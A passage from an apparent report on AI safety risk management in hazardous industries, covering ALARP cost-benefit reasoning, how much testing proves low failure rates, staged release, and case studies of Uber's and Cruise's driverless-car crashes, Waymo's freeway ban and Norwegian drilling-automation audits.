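|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.4 | £905,600 | 0.17 | Buy |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.04 | £90,560 | 1.7 | Buy |
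| 2 in 100,000 | 0.004 | £9,056 | 17 | No need to buy |

The answer changes if the original estimate is about six times too high, which is well within the range of error. Even then, the company's case would be weak, because 17 is only 1.7 times the limit of ten. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, if the inputs are uncertain by a factor of three, a result less than three times the limit is not compelling unless the company has already used the most cautious values.

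The calculation also leaves out benefits that HSE would count. In the checklist's example of an explosion that kills 20 people, injuries add 39% to the value of the lives saved. The company must also subtract from the cost any damage that the alarm would prevent. If the accident would destroy £100 million of plant, the alarm saves an average of £40,000 in damage even in the bottom row. With both corrections, the cost in that row falls to about nine times the benefit, and the company has to buy the alarm after all. But discounting future benefits at the checklist's rate of 1.5% a year would lower their value by about 14%, enough that the company would no longer have to buy it.

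A low estimate of the risk reduces what the company must spend, both by lowering the calculated benefit of the alarm and by supporting a lower disproportion factor. Under HSE's circular, the factor should be at least ten near the unacceptable region but only one or two near the broadly acceptable one. If the company argued for a factor of three in the bottom row, it would have to spend at most about £27,000.

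Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on who bears it. If the same ten workers were always near the reactor, each would face a yearly risk of about 2 in 10,000, which is in the tolerable region for workers. If the ten people at risk were instead neighbours who were always at home, the same figure would exceed the limit for the public, and no cost-benefit calculation could justify leaving the risk that high.

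### Why estimates for AI are weak

The decision about the alarm depends on whether the AI misses one dangerous pressure rise in 100 or one in 1,000. Testing can help settle this, but proving that failures are rare takes a surprising number of tests.

If the AI fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the AI would pass all *n* tests only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

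| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

On the basic calculation, the company could justify leaving out the alarm only by showing that the AI misses fewer than about one rise in 600. That would take about 1,800 tests without a failure. If each test costs more than about £80, buying the alarm is cheaper than proving that the plant doesn't need it.

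A company that wants to leave out a safeguard has to allow for the AI system failing more often than it hopes, so it should use the upper bound on the failure rate rather than the most likely rate. The upper bound is, in fairness, pessimistic, because a system that has passed 300 tests probably fails less often than once in 100.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand readings taken a second apart during one pressure rise are closer to one test than to 3,000. Real rises happen once in 50 years, so nearly all the tests would have to come from a simulator, and an error in the simulator would affect every one. Retraining changes the model, so the company may have to start the count again.

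A more basic problem, according to NCC Group, is that engineers often can't fully specify what an AI system should do or trace how it reaches a decision. This limits what testing can achieve, because a model may behave well in two tested cases and badly in an untested case between them. NCC Group also considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning while in use, since the company would have to show that every possible change was safe.

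Reported failure rates offshore are far higher than one in 1,000. Lootz and colleagues, who work for Havtil, write that many models show an accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90% in testing. A model with 90% accuracy makes 100 times as many errors as one that fails once in 1,000, and a model with 70% accuracy makes 300 times as many.

These figures are only a rough guide. Lootz and colleagues do not say which models they mean or what those models predicted, and newer models may do better. Many errors are also harmless, such as a false alarm about a healthy pump. But accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. At the plant with 500 relief valves, where yearly tests find about ten that have seized, a tool that classified every valve as healthy would be 98% accurate but would find none of the seized valves.

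Combining safeguards is usually easier than perfecting one. If the AI misses one dangerous rise in 100 and a separate alarm also misses one in 100, both will miss the same rise about once in 10,000, if their failures are unrelated. The company can support each one-in-100 figure with about 300 tests, whereas it would need 30,000 to show that a single system misses only one in 10,000. The advantage disappears if both rely on the same sensor.

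### Norway's definition of risk

Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths hides how well the probability is known. Suppose two AI systems each have an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but one estimate comes from 30 failures in 30,000 realistic tests and the other is a guess by an engineer at the supplier. If a failure of either system would kill the same number of people, the multiplication gives the same result for both.

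Norway's offshore regulations have avoided this since 2015 by defining risk as the consequences of an activity, with associated uncertainty. According to Lootz and colleagues, Havtil wanted the clarification because some companies focused too narrowly on probabilities and past incidents. That approach works reasonably well for stable, familiar processes but badly for AI, because the industry has few records of AI to learn from. Under the Norwegian definition, the system with the guessed failure rate carries more risk, and the company should treat it more cautiously until it knows more.

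The company can learn more about the risk or make the outcome depend less on what it doesn't know. For the reactor, it could run more tests, or it could buy the alarm without first finding out whether the AI misses one rise in 100 or one in 1,000. Adding a safeguard like this is attractive when it is cheap and the accident would be terrible.

Under the definition, directors should be more careful when they know less, but its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much more. The extra care could cost £150,000 or £15 million, and a nervous manager could use the definition to reject anything new. British regulators take a similar position but still use numbers. In its circular, HSE expected companies facing large uncertainty or a severe worst case to adopt measures that looked reasonable at first sight. ONR asks for cautious assumptions and for tests of how much the answer changes when those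 assumptions change.

ONR warns that too much caution can also mislead, because overly pessimistic assumptions about severe accidents can make every further safety measure look useless. For example, if a company assumes that everyone on site will die whatever it does, a better evacuation plan appears to save nobody. More evidence is not always worth collecting, either. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry drawn up with companies and regulators, accepts rough estimates where they suit the size of the risk. Such estimates make sense for a document-search tool, but they are little help with an AI system relied on to stop a pressure rise from killing ten people.

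### Releasing a tool in stages

Norwegian rules also require a company to gather knowledge before it relies on a new technology. Section 9 of the facilities regulations, quoted by Lootz and colleagues, makes technology qualification compulsory, with criteria for development, testing and use. The company must also be able to document that a new solution is as safe as the accepted one, which also rules out reverse ALARP.

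Setting the criteria beforehand matters because people tend to lower a standard once they have seen the results. A team that has spent a year on a tool and finds that it misses 12% of seized valves will be tempted to set the acceptable miss rate at 15%.

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity by its readiness level. NASA's scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in operation. The offshore industry commonly uses a scale from 0 to 7. A company can require evidence from each stage before it allows a tool to do more in the next, as in this scheme for the relief valves.

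| Stage | What the tool may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Make predictions while the old schedule stays in force | It predicts 29 seized valves without a miss, and false alarms stay below a set limit |
| Earlier tests only | Bring tests forward | Planners with a normal workload catch bad recommendations that engineers have planted |
| Limited postponement | Postpone tests on up to 100 valves, if earlier tests elsewhere keep the site average at 1% | A random sample of postponed valves contains no more seized ones than the tool predicted |
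| Wider postponement | Postpone more tests, up to a new limit from the board | The sampling continues, and a major update sends the tool back to parallel running |

Readiness levels suit hardware better than AI. A pump that has worked for years in the North Sea remains proven as long as its design stays the same. An AI model can drift, and a retrained model is partly a new product. A model proven at one site may also be unreliable at the next. The company therefore needs to record the model version and the site where it worked with each readiness level, and be willing to lower the level.

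The levels also measure maturity rather than safety. A tool can reach the top of the scale after several years without a dangerous event to test its response. Staged release exposes common errors well, such as false alarms or planners who accept everything, but for rare failures the company still needs the thousands of tests or a separate safeguard.

### Grading AI by consequence and autonomy

A company with a hundred AI tools can't examine all of them this closely. In *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (September 2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest grading each use by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does on its own.

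| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Most freedom to use the AI | Less time to correct a fault, so upkeep matters more |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Thorough checks of the output before anyone acts on it | The AI has to work, or a more robust system has to limit the harm |

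The grid improves on a scale that measures only autonomy. A search tool is at the lowest level of NCC Group's scale, but its answers need thorough checks if engineers use them to design a shutdown system. The relief-valve tool belongs in the same box, because the three regulators place AI that helps maintain safety systems there. That box and the one to its right differ in whether somebody has time to check the output. A planner has weeks to question a postponed test, but an operator may have seconds to question an AI system that reports normal reactor pressure.

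An operator can grade an AI tool's risk too low by looking only at the equipment the tool directly affects. The regulators give the example of an AI system that finds ways to reduce maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. Less maintenance could make the turbine trip more often, and each trip could shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its safety systems.

The regulators also advise companies to use the simplest technology that will do the job, since engineers can analyse more of the ways it might fail. For some uses, they say, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify. For others, a failure may be tolerable because the benefit is larger. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might damage the box, but it also spares workers a dose of radiation.

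The document sets no requirements, and the grid contains no numbers. Two managers could disagree in good faith about whether a failure would "significantly" affect safety, and a manager with a deadline has a reason to choose the upper row. A board can limit this by having someone outside the project assign the grade.

Later work for the British regulator has kept AI within the ordinary framework. ONR's ALARP guide of October 2025 sets no separate test for AI. In 2026 research for ONR, NCC Group recommends that companies study the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI, before they analyse the AI itself.

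The more safety relies on an AI system, the more a company has to explain about it. In its policy on AI, ONR (2024) reported that no British civil nuclear site had yet used AI for a critical safety function. Where conventional safeguards can control the risk without the AI, the company only has to show that an AI failure could not cause harm. The £150,000 alarm would catch missed pressure rises, and if it could control the risk by itself, the company would no longer have to prove that the AI almost never fails.

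## How safeguards erode under schedule pressure: automated driving

Releasing an AI tool in stages protects a plant only while the company keeps to the stages. Each restriction slows the work or costs money, and a manager can usually relax one without visible harm. Two theories describe how companies gradually relax safeguards until there is an accident. Driverless car companies are a useful test of both theories because they depend on AI, compete to expand, and have had crashes that investigators documented in detail. Each crash hurt one person, so these are not major accidents, but some of the decisions behind them resemble those made at a refinery.

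### Rasmussen's three boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) starts from the observation that no instruction covers every detail of a job, so people choose the order of their tasks, how fast they work and how thoroughly they check. Three boundaries limit this freedom. If the work costs too much, the company fails. If it takes too much effort, people cannot or will not do it. Beyond the third boundary, the work is no longer safe.

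Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, while workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both tend to push work towards the safety boundary, although nobody intends this. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and steady pressure makes these variations drift that way.

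The first two boundaries are easy to notice, because losses appear in the accounts and tired workers complain. The safety boundary is much harder to see. Hazardous plants have several barriers against the same accident, so when one fails or someone bypasses it, nothing happens. Suppose a dangerous situation arises ten times a year, and each barrier independently fails to stop it one time in ten.

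| Barriers in place | Average time between accidents | Chance of a year without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 100 years | 99% |
| Two | 10 years | 90% |
| One | 1 year | 35% |

A manager who removes the first barrier makes an accident ten times as likely, but will probably still see no accident that year. A manager in another department may then remove the second barrier, assuming that the other two are still in place. Rasmussen makes this point about people as well as equipment, arguing that how close one person is to the boundary depends on what others have done to their own defences.

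Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that such an accident needs only a trigger, and that if the company had prevented this one, another would probably have caused the accident later. The budget cuts at Texas City fit this description well.

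He is sceptical of two common remedies. A safety campaign counters the pressure for efficiency only while the campaign lasts. A wider safety margin may achieve little, because people tend to adapt to it and use it up. He would rather find the boundary, show it to the people doing the work, and let them practise working near it. This is hard to do for AI, since a company may need thousands of tests to find out how often a system fails.

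### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process that can happen even when everyone is being careful. Equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate, find an explanation or a partial fix, and decide the risk is acceptable. The equipment then works, which seems to confirm their decision. When something slightly worse happens, they compare it with the last incident they accepted rather than with the original standard.

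The idea comes from Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. The weak point was the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to accept the problem as a tolerable risk. The forecast for the night before the launch was 22°F (−5.5°C), and 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone conference, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts. The engineers who objected lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, rejects the usual explanation that managers knowingly overrode the engineers to meet a schedule. She also blames knowledge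 that stayed inside separate parts of the organisation and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results, according to PSNet's summary, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005). This was the 25th shuttle launch. By the formula in the previous section, the 24 earlier safe returns showed, with 95% confidence, only that the risk of disaster was no more than about 12% per flight.

The two theories imply different remedies. Rasmussen's drift depends on pressure, so a later deadline or a larger budget should slow it. Vaughan's process could continue without any deadline, because it depends on what people compare each new problem with. Technology qualification helps with Vaughan's process because the company judges a tool by criteria it wrote before anyone saw the results.

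Like the investigations of the Snorre A blowout, both theories are open to the objection that they were written with hindsight, and that companies that had no accident might have relaxed just as many rules. Rasmussen's own evidence strengthens this objection. He found that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, even at nuclear plants, so an investigator can easily find a broken rule after any accident. If rule-breaking is that common, finding it does little to explain why a particular accident happened.

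*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift in several scenarios. This shows that the theory is consistent, because the forces it describes are enough to produce the drift, but it does not show how often real companies drift. To measure that, researchers would have to record the state of safeguards at many companies and then track which ones had accidents. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from cases where records made before the accident show who removed which safeguard, and why.

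### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Such records exist for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate the companies involved. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash second by second.

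The car's sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also had no way to represent a pedestrian intending to cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency but, as designed, delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. By then braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

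The design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash.

Uber had weakened several other safeguards, each for its own reason.

| Safeguard | Before the crash | Reason | After the crash |
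|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Removed in September and October 2017 | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more test cars | Restored |
| Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking | Switched off whenever Uber's system was driving | Possible interference between radars | Left on, after Uber changed its radar frequency |
| Emergency braking by Uber's own system | Delayed by one second, and withheld if it could not prevent a crash | Risk of braking hard for a false alarm | No delay, and the car brakes even if it can only reduce the impact |
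| Supervision of operators | Cameras recorded them, but supervisors rarely watched | None given | A camera sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when an operator looks away |

Any one of these safeguards might have saved the woman's life. Volvo ran simulations and concluded that its standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The British organisation Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. A second operator might have noticed the woman, and the first would probably have been less willing to watch television in front of a colleague.

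This is close to what Rasmussen describes. The engineers who delayed the braking relied on an attentive operator. Managers then gave that operator the second person's work, so she had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB noted that technical problems had already led Uber to remove or limit other safeguards, which made the loss of the second operator matter more. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

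The evidence for schedule pressure is weaker. Uber told investigators that it moved to one operator to put more test cars on the road, but the NTSB does not mention a deadline. This shows pressure for output. We can only infer schedule pressure from it, on the grounds that a company usually wants more test miles so it can finish sooner.

Vaughan's theory fits less well, because the NTSB describes no series of meetings in which managers accepted one incident after another, as NASA's managers did. Some evidence does support it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which could have made managers overconfident, although most of those runs probably did not involve anyone crossing in front of the car. Managers also knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 doing so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. They treated this as individual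 misconduct, and spot checks, which might have shown how common it was, remained infrequent.

Some safeguards had never existed at Uber's automated driving group, which had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it. Uber had a drug-testing policy but applied it sporadically, and never tested this operator, even after the crash. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her, and treated the lapse as evidence of how well the company followed its own rules.

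The NTSB named the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then it had set up a safety department, independent of the engineers who developed the cars, and hired people with long experience of safety management to lead it. Any employee could now ask for a halt to testing. Operators could spend no more than four hours a shift in the driver's seat, down from ten. At the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, and expected its full safety management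 system to take another four or five years.

### Why people monitor automation poorly

The employee was watching television while responsible for a moving car, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. Researchers have found this in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB summarized the research as showing that people are consistently "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures.

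Greater reliability makes the problem worse, because people become less attentive and detect failures less well when failures are rare. If a system needs help once in 500 working hours, someone who works 40 hours a week will see this about four times a year. The rest of the time, they learn that close attention makes no difference. The Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times with the car driving itself.

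A bored monitor can cancel out much of the benefit of a better system. Suppose an early version needs help once in 50 hours and its monitor misses one failure in ten, which allows one accident in 500 hours. A new version needs help only once in 500 hours, but its bored monitor misses half of the failures, which allows one accident in 1,000 hours. The accident rate has only halved, even though the system needs help one-tenth as often. If managers then remove another safeguard because the system has improved, the work could easily become more dangerous than it was with the early version.

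Complacency is lower when the task is simple, according to research the NTSB cites. But Uber's operators had to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands and one foot hovering over the controls, and record unusual events.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people struggle to understand how AI systems work, where their limits are and how reliable they are. A person monitoring a system cannot save attention for the situations it handles badly without knowing what those situations are. The Tempe operator was on a straight, lit road with little traffic and had no obvious reason to expect trouble.

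A human in the loop is therefore a barrier with its own failure rate, which changes as the AI improves. Companies in many industries, including offshore oil, rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes, but a company that has never measured how many they catch doesn't know how reliable they are. It can measure this by planting known errors or by reviewing recordings of operators from cameras like those Uber had installed before the crash.

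Alert operators do intervene, so the research does not show that human monitoring is useless. Two operators with short shifts and a working alarm should do better than one with neither. But Uber's later system measured only where an operator was looking, and an operator can look at the road while thinking about something else. A similar problem arises when a planner approves postponing valve tests, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the planner has read the recommendation.

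### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, which had no operator in the car and belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. She landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her, and most human drivers need around 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard.

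The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, making her injuries worse. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull the car over out of traffic after such a collision. A map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. These technical findings come from the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise had hired.

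Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services (Cruise, 2024). By 3:45 on the morning after the crash, an engineer had posted on an internal channel that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew before the company's meetings with officials began that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself".

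| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October |
|---|---|
| The mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Staff played or tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody mentioned the dragging. |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times and without faults. Officials asked about the dragging. |
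| CPUC | A telephone call that left out the dragging. Cruise says it offered the video, and a CPUC analyst says it did not. |
| Journalists | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |

NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours, but the DMV had to wait ten days and first learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its written reports to NHTSA until the third, 30 days after the crash. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing the reports, with little oversight from the company's lawyers.

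Quinn Emanuel attributed these failures to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of what the company owed them. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and senior executives concentrated on correcting them. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Nobody took charge of ensuring that every regulator got the full facts. More than 200 people passed through an online "war room", and the chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within a day.

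The lawyers did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. They reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day. They did find some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Cruise and GM were paying for the review. The lawyers read 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators, and they could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Their conclusion looks generous because Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors, in November 2024, that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

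The silence also mattered for safety, because every car in the fleet could make the same mistake. In Rasmussen's theory, regulators and managers control a hazard as a thermostat controls a room's temperature, and he warns that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The DMV could not judge whether the cars were safe without knowing that one had dragged a woman along the street. Cruise's leaders knew on 3 October, but the company kept its driverless service running until the DMV suspended its permit on 24 October. Cruise then paused driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 driving systems to change the software.

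Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's conclusions, created a chief safety officer post, and announced that nine people had left in December, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams. The chief executive had also left, and the company cut 24% of its jobs. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case that could have brought a $1.5 million fine, according to Fortune (2024), and eventually paid $112,500. NHTSA separately fined it $1.5 million in September 2024. These sums were trivial for a company of GM's size, but losing the permit had stopped the service at once. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the driverless taxi business, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

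The Cruise case is a weak test of both theories. Quinn Emanuel did not examine how Cruise had managed the safety of its cars, and Exponent did not examine the company's safety culture. Cruise was certainly under pressure to expand. In its annual report for 2022, GM gave Cruise the goal of delivering its services "as soon as possible", while describing safety as the "gating metric", the measure that would decide how fast Cruise could grow. But neither investigation shows managers removing a safeguard from the cars to meet that goal. They show how executives behaved in the day after an accident, when telling regulators everything would have hurt the company. That evidence is relevant to management commitment as defined here, but it covers only a short period.

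### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the best published safety record of the three. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Waymo did the analysis itself and had to decide which human drivers were comparable. A fair comparison must cover the same kinds of road and allow for minor human crashes that go unreported. But even if the human crash rate Waymo used were twice as high as it should be, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

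Deaths are harder to assess. Cruise puts deaths on US roads at more than 40,000 a year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles in that time, so there are about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to three or four deaths. With so few expected, one bad crash more or less would change the comparison completely. As with refineries, a good record on common injuries is weaker evidence about rare, serious accidents.

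An average can also hide a particular weakness. On 11 November 2026 the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that another car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have appeared in its injury figures.

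By 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway rides across the country, although the order applied only to California. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City streets probably account for most of the 270 million miles, and if so, the 82% figure is weak evidence about freeways. The order also covers testing, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), so Waymo cannot use driverless test runs on California freeways to show it has solved the problem.

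Waymo's managers gave up income from freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which California's order did not cover. Giving up income is better evidence of commitment than a statement would be, but the managers may have acted because they expected other states to follow California, or feared what a crash that week would do to the company. It was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides. It may have resumed them before solving the original problem, or a new problem may have appeared. If managers had come to treat harmless entries into construction zones as normal, that would be a clear example of Vaughan's process. Nothing published about the company's internal discussions settles the question.

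Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports two further problems, one of which had no fix at the time. Recalls, like near-miss reports, are hard to interpret, because a company may find more faults either because it looks harder or because it has more of them. Recalls do show that a software fault can be present in every car of a driverless fleet at once, whereas a tired driver endangers the people near one car.

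### What three companies can show about managers

The three companies are hard to rank, and differences between them are hard to credit to their managers, because the evidence about each covers different things. Independent investigators examined decisions made at Uber before a crash. Lawyers working for Cruise examined what its executives did after a crash. Waymo measured its own results, and outsiders know little about the decisions behind them. A weak safety culture at Waymo could go unnoticed because its technology is good, and Cruise may have managed some risks well that nobody investigated.

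The companies also differ in more than their management. Uber was testing an early system in 2018, with a person in the car, in a state that required no safety application. Waymo's figures run to 2026 and come from a commercial service. Better sensors, more experience, more money and stricter regulators could explain part of its record. Nobody surveyed management commitment at the three companies in the same way, and even if someone had, three companies are far too few to separate its effect from the effects of these other differences. Two of the three are well documented only because something went wrong.

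All three companies developed the AI they put on the road. A chemical company that buys its AI from a supplier might not know that a safeguard exists, let alone that someone has switched it off. In that respect, the problem may be worse at other operators than it was at Uber.

The Uber case shows that managers had alternatives. Engineers stopped the radars from interfering with each other by changing a frequency. The cars had carried a second operator until the previous autumn, and they already had cameras. These safeguards needed no scientific breakthrough, so their absence reflected how the company had chosen to spend its time and money. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because each decision had a technical or practical justification. The danger came from the combination of decisions, and Uber had nobody whose main job was to examine their combined effect.

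An operator can give somebody that job before an accident. One way to make Rasmussen's boundary visible is to keep a single list of every safeguard the company has switched off, weakened or postponed, with the reason, who approved it and the deadline for restoring it. For the relief-valve tool, the list might include late retraining, a reduced sample of test valves and a planner's post left vacant. Each entry could look harmless to the department that made it, so the directors should see them together and ask which of the remaining safeguards each entry relies on.

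## What Norway's offshore regulator found inside operators

Most decisions about safeguards stay inside a company unless an accident brings in investigators. Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), sees some of them earlier because it sends auditors to interview staff and read internal documents, often on the rig or in the control room. It publishes what they find. The auditors record a "non-conformity" when they can prove a breach of the regulations and an "improvement point" when they only suspect one. Between 2021 and 2026 they examined how three oil companies, Equinor, Vår Energi and Aker BP, introduced automation into drilling and production.

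### What the drilling software does

A driller in a cabin on the rig controls the drill and the flow of heavy fluid down the hole. The fluid's pressure holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If it falls too low, gas can enter the well and cause a blowout.

Automated drilling control takes over part of this work. It combines measurements from the well with a digital twin, a computer model of the well that updates during drilling, and can use the model to operate equipment. Novos, from the American company NOV, connects the separate programs, including Sekal's DrillTronics, and gives the driller screens for using them. The oil companies expect the driller to watch the system and step in when necessary, so it has limited control in NCC Group's sense.

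None of the audit reports describes Novos as machine learning, and much of it may be ordinary programmed logic. But Lootz and colleagues, who work for the regulator, count automated drilling among the AI systems that are starting to control processes directly. The audits are therefore good evidence of how operators adopt software that acts on its own, but weak evidence of how they handle problems specific to trained models, such as drift.

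### Speed targets on the Transocean Enabler, 2021

In October 2021 auditors visited the Transocean Enabler, a rig drilling for Equinor on the Johan Castberg field. The rig used DrillTronics with a control system other than Novos. Havtil reported six non-conformities, in areas including training, procedures and alarms. Five were breaches by Transocean, the drilling contractor, and one by Equinor.

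*Report of an audit of technology development* (2021), by Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (renamed Havtil in 2024), found Equinor in breach for not checking its contractor's work. Equinor required Transocean to use automated drilling but left others to assess the risks. The supplier and a classification society, a body that certifies ships and offshore equipment, were to examine the technology itself, and Transocean was to examine the risks of using it on the rig. Transocean could not produce an analysis of those risks. Equinor had not noticed because it had not checked Transocean's work and had no plans to do so.

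Equinor's assessment of Transocean included how fast the rig worked and how efficiently it used the automation. Auditors saw 28 "micro-KPIs", performance targets for parts of the job, measured in minutes and seconds, and the crew heard the latest results in daily meetings. Drillers and supervisors said the targets put them under so much time pressure that it affected safe working. On Zohar's model, a crew would learn more about the company's priorities from a daily meeting about minutes and seconds than from a safety policy.

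Drillers commonly spent three to six hours in the operator's chair, and sometimes a whole shift, because nobody had set a limit. Temporary workers often did not know the system, so permanent staff had to take over the harder jobs.

The companies had also made about 300 updates, fixes and improvements to the software since installing it. They had mostly assessed whether each change was safe in itself, and auditors could not establish how anyone had judged the changes' effect on drilling, either individually or together. The auditors recorded this only as an improvement point, but it is the weakness Rasmussen described.

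The auditors interviewed 13 people on one rig, so their account of the workload relies on a small group. They also praised the companies for holding workshops where drilling staff helped design the screens, but the crew had far less protection once the system was running.

### Novos on the Askepott, 2022

In March and April 2022, auditors examined the Askepott, a rig that KCA Deutag ran for Equinor on the Oseberg field. They found seven non-conformities. Six were breaches by KCA Deutag, and the seventh concerned Equinor's decision to adopt Novos.

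Norwegian rules require technology qualification, but Equinor at first treated Novos as an upgrade, according to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022). Equinor did start a qualification process, but took several steps late or not at all.

| Step | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Start qualification | Equinor started two months after signing the purchase contract |
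| Assess the risks before calling the system "ready for first use" | Equinor could not explain when or how it had done this |
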